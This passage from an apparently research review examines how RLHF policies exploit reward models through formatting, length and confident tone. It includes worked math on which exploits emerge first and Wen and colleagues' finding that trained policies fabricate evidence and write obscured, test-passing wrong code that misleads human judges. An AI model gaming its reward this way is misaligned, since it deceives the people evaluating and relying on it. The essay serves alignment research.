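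Training changed the policy much more. These runs started from a model that had not been through preference training and almost never used bold text. In offline DPO, the reward model labels one batch of answers from the starting policy. In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model labels those. The table shows the spread of formatting alongside the policies' scores on two mathematics tests and a programming test.

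| | Answers with bold (%) | Answers with lists (%) | Length-controlled AlpacaEval (%) | GSM8K, maths (%) | MATH (%) | HumanEval, code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Online DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

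The online methods increased the use of bold text far more than offline DPO did. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, the online DPO policy showed about as much format bias as the offline policy did after 60,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training exploits a bias more efficiently because the policy keeps trying new responses and the reward model keeps scoring them.

They also claim that a policy can exploit formatting much more easily than it can improve content. If true, this would help explain why stylistic exploits come first, but they don't test it directly. The table gives it some indirect support. Online DPO doubled the share of answers with lists and raised the share with bold text from almost none to more than a quarter, while the mathematics scores rose by less than four points and the programming score fell slightly.

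This comparison is biased towards formatting, though, because the researchers had trained the reward model to favour bold text and lists, and nothing in the experiment gave a comparable reward for better arithmetic or code. The AlpacaEval score also more than tripled, but better content and more bold text could both have raised it, since the score corrects for length but not for formatting, and its judge was a version of GPT-4. A fair test would offer the policy the same reward for a formatting change and for a real improvement, and record which it learned sooner.

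Formatting spread even without deliberately added pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured two policies that other teams had trained from the same starting model, using reward models trained on larger preference datasets. The online DPO policy from the RLHFlow project used bold text in 41.5 per cent of answers, more than any policy trained on the deliberately biased reward. The PPO policy from OpenRLHF used bold text in only 7.9 per cent of answers, but used lists in 57.4 per cent.

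A reward model can lose most of its preference for formatting with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two-output design to separate formatting from the rest of the reward. The win rate fell from 89.0 to 50.5 per cent for bold text and from 92.5 to 53.0 per cent for lists. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell slightly for chat, from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent, and rose for reasoning, from 85.1 to 89.7 per cent. They had removed the test pairs in which only one answer used the formatting, so the result shows that the model could judge the remaining pairs without the preference. Deleting every training comparison that contained the formatting worked less well, because it removed 57 per cent of the data and lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories.

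### What happened when Chatbot Arena controlled for style

Chatbot Arena's votes allow a direct comparison between length and formatting. The site's ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a strength. In 2024, LMSYS added four style terms to the regression:

log odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + length + headers + bold + lists

Each style term is a fitted coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two answers in that feature. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts for more between short answers. Before rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

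The coefficient for length was 0.249, so a difference of one unit on the rescaled measure multiplied the longer answer's odds of winning by about 1.28. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, that would raise the longer one's chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. A one-unit difference in lists would raise the chance from 50 to 51 per cent.

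Formatting seemed more important when the regression left length out. The coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included, because answers with more formatting also tend to be longer. The length coefficient barely changed when LMSYS added the formatting terms, falling from 0.267 to 0.249. Most of the apparent effect of formatting on these votes was therefore an effect of length. This comparison comes closest to separating the two effects, but it measures how people chose between many different models, not how much one policy gained from each feature during RLHF.

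After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leading model, a version of ChatGPT-4o, stayed first whichever features LMSYS controlled for. Small coefficients can still matter for individual models. Controlling for formatting alone lifted Claude 3 Opus by eight places, compared with two for length alone, though the formatting terms in that version also captured some of the effect of length.

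LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of the improvement to style. Randomised trials could separate the effects of style and quality, and LMSYS planned to run some.

The site, now called Arena, still uses the method. According to Arena's *FAQ*, its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula partly because it is easy to extend, for example with style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extends the method with the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Arena warns that this analysis is also observational, and that positive sentiment and good answers may go together for other reasons.

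The effect of style varies by setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary ranking the default again for search models, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, it added corrections for two biases unrelated to writing style. In a new type of battle that starts mid-conversation, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier replies came from a model by the same company.

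Developers have also tuned models for these votes. In April 2025, Arena stated that a version of Llama 4 on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). In that statement, Arena didn't say which features of the answers the customisation changed.

### Stated confidence before and after training

A confident tone is harder to count than bold text, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used numerical confidence scores. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, one better and one worse, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question explained the scale.

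Leng and colleagues then compared two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, for both the better and the worse answers. Favouring high confidence is reasonable for a good answer, but a well-calibrated reward model should favour low confidence for a worse one, so the result on the worse answers shows a bias. When the researchers gave the worse answer in each pair a high score and the better answer a low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

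To see whether trained policies showed the same tendency, Leng and colleagues asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They tested two models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, and compared each with its version from before preference training. The earlier versions gave a wide range of ratings, but after training most ratings were near the top of the scale.

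Researchers measured calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, in further runs on two model families. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 on 100 answers and gets 70 of them right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. A second measure, AUC, shows how reliably right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Across six datasets, standard PPO generally made the models more accurate but worsened both measures. The effect may not be universal, since plain RLHF left stated confidence unchanged in a 2026 run covered in a later section.

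Leng and colleagues suggest that the bias in the reward models caused the overconfidence. However, the standard PPO runs used prompts that did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had little opportunity to reward high numbers directly. Training may have rewarded confident wording in general, and the policies may then have carried that confidence over to numerical ratings, but the experiment doesn't test that step.

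The gain in accuracy did not require overconfidence. In one of their two remedies, Leng and colleagues remove the confidence statement from an answer, score the rest and compare the result with a running average of recent scores. High confidence then raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. With a stated confidence of 90 per cent, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 points and an answer one point below loses 0.8. The other remedy retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. Compared with standard PPO, this reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73.

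In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to write more or less assertively and had people mark the errors. The annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also report what they call preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

### When is confidence style, and when is it misleading content?

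Under the working rule so far, a more confident tone starts as style if training raises it on right and wrong answers alike, and counts as misleading content if training raises it mainly on wrong ones. "Alike" needs a more exact definition, because a reward that does not depend on correctness can still change wrong answers more than right ones.

Suppose a model words 80 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong answers confidently, and hedges the rest. The reward model adds the same bonus for confident wording whether the answer is right or wrong. By the formula for the optimal policy, the bonus multiplies the odds that a given answer is worded confidently rather than hedged by exp(bonus/β). If that factor is 9, the odds for right answers rise from 4 to 36, so 97 per cent of them are now worded confidently. The odds for wrong answers rise from 1 to 9, so 90 per cent of them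 are now worded confidently. The same bonus has increased confident wording by 17 percentage points on right answers and 40 on wrong ones.

Researchers should therefore compare changes in odds. If the odds change by the same factor for right and wrong answers, that indicates a stylistic exploit. A larger factor for wrong answers indicates misleading content. These labels describe how the change arose and don't measure its harm. In this example, readers used to see a hedge on half of the wrong answers and now see one on a tenth.

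By this rule, the overconfidence that Leng and colleagues found looks more like style, because their reward models favoured high confidence on better and worse answers alike. The lower AUC after PPO does not settle the question, because AUC can fall even when training has not singled out wrong answers. If nearly all ratings move to 9 or 10, right and wrong answers end up with the same ratings. The missing measurement is the average bonus for high confidence on right answers and on wrong ones.

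The result from Hosking and colleagues suggests the opposite for human evaluators. If an assertive tone hides factual errors, it raises the rating of a wrong answer more than that of a right one. A reward model that learned this pattern from human labels would reward assertiveness more in wrong answers, and a policy trained on it would learn to mislead. Whether the same wording is a stylistic exploit or misleading content can therefore depend on the evaluator.

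Some expressions of confidence are also factual claims, and these don't need the rule about odds. "Antibiotics definitely shorten a cold" is a wrong answer in a confident tone. If the model checked nothing, "I checked three clinical trials, and antibiotics shorten a cold" adds invented evidence, which counts as misleading content whenever it leads the evaluator to accept the answer.

One of the formatting examples in *From Lists to Emojis* may be a case of this kind. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the preference for links with a prompt that asks for sentences from reliable sources containing the exact words "There are great options". The preferred answer gives two such sentences and attributes them to the Guardian and Forbes. The rejected answer declines to provide verbatim excerpts and offers a summary instead. Zhang and colleagues do not check whether the two quotations are real. If the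 model made them up, the evaluator rewarded false evidence, and the paper classified that error as a formatting preference.

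## Why would cheap features be exploited first?

Zhang and colleagues claim that formatting is easier to exploit than content. If so, the formula for the optimal policy offers a possible explanation. Under weak optimisation, the behaviours that change most are those that already vary considerably between answers and tend to go with high scores. Length usually meets both conditions, but so do some kinds of misleading content, so the explanation doesn't imply that style is always exploited first.

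### How behaviour changes under weak optimisation

Shapira and colleagues proved the central result while studying sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when it is false. The result holds for any measurable behaviour. Let g(y) be the measurement of that behaviour in answer y, such as the answer's length, or 1 if the answer contains invented evidence and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy gives each answer y the probability ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z, where t = 1/β is the tilt strength.

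When t is small, exp(t · r) is close to 1 + t · r, and Z is close to 1 + t · (average reward). Dividing the first by the second shows that optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by about

1 + t · (r(y) − average reward)

So answers that score above average become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. Multiplying this factor by g and averaging over the reference policy's answers gives the change in the behaviour:

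change in average g ≈ t · Cov(g, r)

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the behaviour tend to score higher, and it grows with the amount by which both quantities vary. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, and that appears in a share p of the reference policy's answers, the rule becomes

change in frequency ≈ t · p(1 − p) · (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it)

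The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a behaviour found in half of all answers and 0.0099 for one found in 1 per cent. With the same reward gap, the common behaviour therefore gains about 25 times as many percentage points. The factor is also small for a behaviour that almost every answer already shows, because it has little room to grow. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is near zero and optimisation hardly increases its sycophancy. This protection weakens as t grows, because even a very rare behaviour can spread if its reward is high enough.

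In the antibiotics example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.325, so the padded answer scores 0.675 above average and the misleading one 1.175 above. But the padded answer is five times as common. At t = 0.1, the rule predicts that the padded answer gains 1.7 percentage points and the misleading answer 0.6. The exact formula gives the same figures to one decimal place.

For larger t, the log of an answer's probability still grows at every step at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, if we recalculate the average as the policy changes. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, which describes how fitter types spread through a population. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses the same form and traces how it was extended from inheritance to trial-and-error learning.

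An answer therefore spreads only while its reward is above the average. In the antibiotics example, the padded answer's share peaks at about 52 per cent near t = 2.2, when the average reward has risen to match the padded answer's reward. The padded answer then loses share to the misleading one, which overtakes it near t = 3.2. A stylistic exploit can come first and later give way to a misleading one even if the reward function stays the same.

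The same approximation relates reward to KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) argues that reward should grow with the square root of the divergence, because a small change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to its size but alters the divergence in proportion to its square. For the optimal policy, the reward gain is about t · Var(r) and the divergence is about t² · Var(r)/2. If the reward is a sum of independent features, each feature's share of the early gain equals its share of the reward variance among the reference policy's answers.

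### Length against fabricated evidence

An invented example shows how far this favours length. Suppose that the reward is

0.5 × length + 2 × fabrication

Length here is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. Fabrication is 1 if an answer contains invented evidence and 0 otherwise, and 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers contain some. The two features are independent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer beats an otherwise equal rival 62 per cent of the time if it is one standard deviation longer, and 88 per cent of the time if it alone contains invented evidence.

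Because the features are independent and their rewards add, the optimal policy adjusts each separately. It shifts the distribution of lengths upwards by 0.5t standard deviations, which raises the reward by 0.5 × 0.5t = 0.25t. It also multiplies the odds of fabrication by exp(2t), and the reward rises by twice the increase in the frequency of fabrication. The last column repeats the calculation for a reference policy that fabricates evidence in 20 per cent of its answers.

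| Tilt strength t | Reward gained from length | Answers with fabrication, from a base of 1% | Reward gained from fabrication, base 1% | Reward gained from fabrication, base 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 2.7% | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.9% | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 80.3% | 1.59 | 1.58 |

With a base rate of 1 per cent for fabrication, length adds more reward at first, and fabrication overtakes it near t = 1.65. By then about a fifth of answers contain invented evidence. The policy is only about 0.8 nats from the reference policy at that point, so the period in which length adds more reward can be short.

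Length takes the lead again near t = 7.9, because fabrication can add at most 1.98 points while the reward for length has no ceiling in this example. Real answers have a maximum length, so this last reversal may never occur in practice.

With a base rate of 20 per cent, fabrication is ahead of length from the start. The two features start equal when 4p(1 − p) = 0.25, at a base rate p of about 6.7 per cent. Above that rate, fabrication comes first by this measure, even though every answer has a length and only some contain fabrication.

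As in the antibiotics example, which feature is exploited first depends on how exploitation is measured. When fabrication starts at 1 per cent, length has added twice as much reward as fabrication by t = 1, but fabrication is already seven times as frequent as it was at the start.

The realistic base rate depends on the task. A model that answers most questions correctly will seldom argue for a wrong answer. On hard problems, it may produce many wrong answers with plausible explanations before any preference training, which gives optimisation plenty of variation to select from. Agreeing with a mistaken user is another misleading behaviour that can be common from the start. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured it, on average, for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts they tested.

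### When strong optimisation reverses the direction

The covariance rule uses the average reward of answers with and without the behaviour. The exact version replaces r with exp(t · r):

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(t · r)) / Z

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let m₁ be the average of exp(t · r) among the reference policy's answers that have it, and m₀ the average among those that don't. Then

change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

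Equivalently, optimisation multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀. As t grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few answers with exceptionally high scores can matter more than all the ordinary ones.

Shapira and colleagues prove that stronger optimisation can reverse the effect on a behaviour. In their construction, every answer with the behaviour scores 1. Most answers without it score 0, but a small fraction score much higher than 1. Weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common because its average reward is higher, but strong optimisation makes it less common because the highest-scoring answers lack it.

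Swapping the two groups makes the case more relevant to misleading content. Suppose that 90 per cent of answers are honest and all score 1. The other 10 per cent try to mislead. Of these, 99 in 100 fail and score 0, but one in 100 is convincing enough to score 5. Misleading answers average only 0.05, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. Their share falls from 10 to 7 per cent at t = 0.5 and is still only 9 per cent at t = 1. It then rises to 32 per cent at t = 1.5 and 77 per cent at t = 2, when nearly all the misleading answers are convincing ones. Someone who tested only the weakly optimised policies would conclude that training reduces deception.

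For best-of-n sampling, Shapira and colleagues show that the average of g changes by n times the covariance between g and Uⁿ⁻¹, the weight an answer gets for its rank. In the same invented case, one answer in 1,000 is both misleading and convincing. Best-of-16 would select such an answer about 1.6 per cent of the time, so misleading content would fall well below its initial 10 per cent. It would rise above that level only if n exceeded about 105. How high these answers score makes no difference here, whereas in KL-regularised training a higher score would make the reversal happen sooner.

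This also complicates attempts to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on a behaviour that stops optimisation from increasing it, which is log(m₁/m₀)/t whenever that is positive. In the jackpot example, no penalty is necessary at t = 1, but at t = 2 it must be at least 1.7 points, so developers who set it after testing the more weakly optimised policy would set it too low. They would also need a reliable detector for the behaviour, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

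### A behaviour has to appear before training can reinforce it

These formulas assume, in effect, an infinite number of samples, but training learns only from the answers the policy happens to produce. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained on 512 answers at each step, 16 for each of 32 prompts, over 200 steps. At that rate, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 20 steps. It would have a 36 per cent chance of not appearing at all in the first 20 steps, and would appear about ten times over the whole run if nothing made it more common.

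The training method sharpens the contrast with length. Baldo and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same prompt. If only one of the 16 contains a behaviour worth 2 extra points and the answers are otherwise equal, that answer scores 1.875 above the average and the others 0.125 below, so training strongly reinforces it. If none or all of the 16 contain the behaviour, the comparison gives no information about it.

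Answers differ in length within almost every group, so almost every prompt shows whether longer answers get more reward. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers appears in only about 15 per cent of groups. One that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers appears in 0.16 per cent of groups, and most training steps contain no such group.

Rarity delays reinforcement but doesn't rule it out. When training used only the reward model, Baldo and colleagues saw the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grow from almost none to about 60 per cent. A model could also reach a rare behaviour through similar but more common ones. If overstating the evidence earns reward, the policy may overstate more often, and outright invention may then become more common than 1 in 10,000. The sampling argument is strongest for exploits that need several unusual elements at once and earn no reward until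 all are present.

The 2025 theory paper *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* ties the progress of optimisation to reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the answers that the current policy produces. It constructs reward models that give one excellent answer a high score and all other answers the same low score. Such a reward model can work well for one starting policy and poorly for another, even when both start with equally good answers on average. Likewise, a bonus for misleading content will have little effect on a policy that almost never produces such content.

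Gradient training can be slow to reinforce rare behaviours even with unlimited samples. Suppose the policy in the length and fabrication example has only two parameters, its average length and the log odds that it fabricates evidence. The gradient of the average reward is a constant 0.5 for length. For fabrication it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of fabrication. This is only 0.02 at the start, because a small change in the log odds of a rare event hardly changes its probability.

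Suppose training follows this gradient with equal step sizes and no KL penalty. By the time length has added 1.98 points of reward, the most that fabrication could ever add, the share of answers with invented evidence has risen only from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. Under the formula for the optimum, fabrication overtakes length when each has added about 0.4 points. The common feature can therefore keep its lead for much longer in unfinished training than the optimal policies would suggest.

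The size of this effect depends on how the policy represents its behaviour. Equal step sizes mean little when one parameter measures length and the other log odds, and a language model has billions of shared parameters rather than two separate ones. Baldo and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, which can partly offset the disadvantage of a small gradient. The calculation gives a reason to expect a delay but doesn't estimate how long it would last in a real run.

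### What the reward model learns first

So far we have assumed a fixed reward with a known bonus for each feature. In RLHF, the reward model has to learn these bonuses from comparisons, and it too may learn length before subtler features.

Singhal and colleagues examined this by training reward models on each of their three datasets for five epochs, or passes through the data. From the second epoch on, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score for every training pair. This difference is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly, and its size reflects the model's confidence. They averaged each pair's differences over these epochs, grouped pairs with similar averages, and calculated how often the longer answer was preferred in each group.

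For most pairs, the difference between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero, so the reward models had learned little that distinguished the answers. When the models confidently scored one answer higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not people had preferred it. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy examples, in which length predicts the preferred answer, may have a disproportionate influence on training.

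This would explain why the imbalance in the data predicts the reward model's bias so poorly. The table shows how often the longer answer won in each dataset, followed by the results for an ordinary reward model and two attempts to reduce its length bias. The correlation is between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
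| Ordinary reward model: accuracy, correlation with length | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Trained with mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

WebGPT had the weakest imbalance but produced the strongest correlation with length. Its reward model was also the least accurate, and its policy's reward gain had the smallest non-length share. Singhal and colleagues suggest that strong length bias is a symptom of a reward model failing to find clear features in most of its data. When they balanced WebGPT by length, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell almost to chance. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained after balancing.

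Giving the reward model another easy feature to learn worked better. In the last row, Singhal and colleagues added pairs that labeled a rejected answer to the right question as better than a preferred answer to some other question. The model could predict these labels from relevance. Its correlation with length fell on all three datasets but remained substantial, and its accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

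Early in training, a feature's frequency can matter more than its reliability. Suppose a reward model adds up weighted features, with all weights starting at zero. For each feature, the first gradient step is proportional to the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time, and the difference in length is coded as +1 when the preferred answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the average is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Now suppose that in 1 per cent of pairs, one answer contains a citation that labellers can see is false, and that answer always loses. The average difference for this feature is only 0.01 in size. The weight on length therefore changes 20 times as fast at first, even though the false citation predicts the winner perfectly whenever it appears.

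Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for their policies for only one or two epochs, which may not have been long enough to learn slow features. A reward model that hasn't learned to recognise a false citation won't penalise it, but it won't specifically reward it either, unless labellers' mistakes have trained it to. Slow learning can therefore delay both the penalty for misleading content and the incentive to produce it.

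### Do neural networks prefer simple features?

Research finds that neural networks often learn simple patterns before complex ones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes one version of this, the distributional simplicity bias. A classifier first separates its inputs by low-order statistics, such as the average of each class, and only later uses more complex relationships between inputs. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, language models similarly learn early in training which word tends to follow which.

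Networks can still rely on a simple feature when a complex one predicts better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises a proof that, in a one-layer network, updates for a simple feature build up steadily while those for a complex feature fluctuate. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that the strongest components of what the networks learn do reflect the photograph. A network may therefore learn a feature without using it in its final prediction.

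*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent. *Position* raises the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, many of which happen to be simple. The calculation about citations is an example, because length gained its advantage there from frequency rather than from being easier to compute.

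The order may also depend on the amount of data and the training method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the data that the rule fails to predict. The theory implies that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when there is enough data to justify the added complexity, and the paper reports the same progression in networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark. More comparisons might therefore teach a reward model to rely less on length, but they might equally teach it a complex feature that is unreliable in other settings. Kasetty and colleagues find that limiting the data sometimes helps for this second reason.

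The choice of optimiser can remove the ordering. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised relative of the optimiser Muon, in deep linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the data one after another. Spectral gradient descent learns them at the same speed, so it finishes learning the smallest ones first.

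Most of this work concerns classifiers, and a reward model is essentially a classifier of pairs. The work applies less directly to the policy, which already learned in pretraining how to write long answers and invent citations. A better reason to expect the policy to exploit length first may be that the same adjustment raises reward on many prompts. Delaying the end of an answer works for both a medical question and a programming question, whereas a convincing false argument has to suit the topic. Sycophancy weakens this contrast, since agreeing with the user is also a general habit that needs little adaptation.

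### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

Whether the reward model favours misleading content depends on how strongly labellers prefer misleading or honest answers, as well as which they choose more often. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, the mean reward gap between answers with and without a behaviour equals the average log odds that people prefer the answer with it. The reward model can therefore favour honest answers on average even if labellers slightly prefer the misleading answer in most comparisons, as long as they prefer the honest one strongly enough in the rest.

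Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of misleading answers are convincing and beat an honest answer 60 per cent of the time. Labellers almost always catch the other 10 per cent, which win only 1 per cent of the time. Misleading answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But if honest answers score 0, the convincing answers score 0.41 and the others score −4.6, so misleading answers average −0.09. The covariance rule therefore predicts that weak optimisation will make misleading content rarer.

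It does, but only up to about t = 0.1. Beyond that, misleading content becomes more common, and at t = 1 its odds are 35 per cent higher than at the start. The policy can avoid only the misleading answers that labellers catch, so a severe penalty for those does little to discourage the rest. An exploit can therefore emerge with very little optimisation even when the average looks safe.

### When features come together

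The worked example treated length and fabrication as independent. In real answers they may not be, since a longer answer has room for more claims, and some of those may be false. If the reward adds up weighted features, the covariance rule gives the early change in any feature as

t × the sum, over all features, of (reward weight × covariance with that feature)

A feature with no bonus of its own can therefore become more common because it accompanies one that has a bonus. Suppose that fabrication gets no bonus, but that answers with invented evidence are on average one standard deviation longer than other answers, with the same spread of lengths. The weight of 0.5 on length then multiplies the odds of fabrication by exp(0.5t). At t = 3, its frequency has risen from 1 to 4.3 per cent. If fabricated answers were shorter than average, the bonus for length would make them rarer.

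In the first case, the stylistic exploit and the misleading content grow together from the beginning. A developer who noticed answers getting longer early in training could not assume that they were still as honest as before.

The order in which features are exploited therefore depends on how common each one is in the reference policy, how much extra reward it brings, and how it correlates with other rewarded features. Developers could estimate all three before training by sampling several thousand answers from the reference policy, scoring them with the reward model and marking which ones mislead. These estimates would be enough to predict the direction of the earliest changes. They would be much less useful for predicting the effects of strong optimisation, which may depend on convincing answers so rare that the sample contains only a handful.

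## Do policies mislead people at ordinary levels of optimisation?

In its strictest form, the hypothesis is that ordinary RLHF produces only stylistic exploits, and that a policy starts to mislead people only when developers optimise harder than usual. One sound experiment in which ordinary training made wrong answers more convincing would refute this. Wen and colleagues tried to provide one using human judges, but other researchers dispute their result. The answer therefore also depends on evidence about sycophancy and training on user feedback.

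### Three training runs and 45 human judges

Most earlier research on misleading models induced the behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive or by designing a reward with a known loophole. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it arises when no one induces it. They fine-tuned open models with about 7 billion parameters on example answers, then trained them with PPO, using a public software library and following what they describe as common practice.

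Two of the three runs used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments in one run, and on about 39,000 general preferences from Chatbot Arena in the other. The third run used algorithmic programming problems from the APPS dataset, with the two-test reward described earlier.

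The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to decide which answer to a question about a passage was correct. The readers could consult the passage. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. No judge saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and judges earned more for correct verdicts. The comparisons used 250 questions from each dataset.

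| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. The false positive rate in the last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained policy getting different questions wrong.

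The first two rows also suggest that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. An accepted wrong answer adds to both approval and error, while an accepted right answer adds to approval and reduces error. If accuracy stayed the same, half the sum of the two increases is the rise in accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers, and half the difference (approval minus error) is the rise in accepted right ones. By this estimate, judges accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and about 5 fewer right ones with the task-specific reward. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one, and in programming about 14 more wrong answers and no more right ones. A small rise in accuracy would change each figure by only half the size of that rise.

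A few careless judges probably did not cause the result. The error rate rose for 71 and 76 per cent of the readers in the two reading runs and for 90 per cent of the programmers. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). Both reading runs started from the same model, whose false positive rate was 41.0 per cent on one set of questions and 46.7 per cent on the other. The choice of questions and judges can evidently shift the rate by several points, but the increases after training were about four times as large as this 5.7-point gap.

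### What made the wrong answers convincing?

Wen and colleagues found that the reading model invented evidence to defend its answers before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model contradicted itself, for instance by starting an argument for one option and ending it in favour of the other. After RLHF, it defended wrong answers more consistently, and judges found its evidence more persuasive.

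In one example, the question was what would happen if funds moved towards open-access journals, and both versions wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. The earlier version gave a general argument about costs and fees. The trained policy gave quotations with precise estimates of the benefit to the British and American economies, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. A judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the trained policy selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even judges who looked them up.

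Fabrication therefore had a high base rate here, and preference training could favour the more convincing inventions without first having to discover the behaviour.

The programming policy learned to write wrong programs that passed the judges' own tests, usually three to five of them, although it had never seen those tests during training. Before RLHF, its wrong programs typically failed the judges' first test. The trained policy also avoided the obvious errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

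The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and the trained policy's program passed only 26.8 per cent. The judge rejected the earlier program because its clear layout exposed the mistake, and accepted the other after it passed every test the judge had written. The reward depended only on whether two tests passed, not on readability, so the messy code was probably a by-product of whatever else training had favoured, though it helped the errors go unnoticed.

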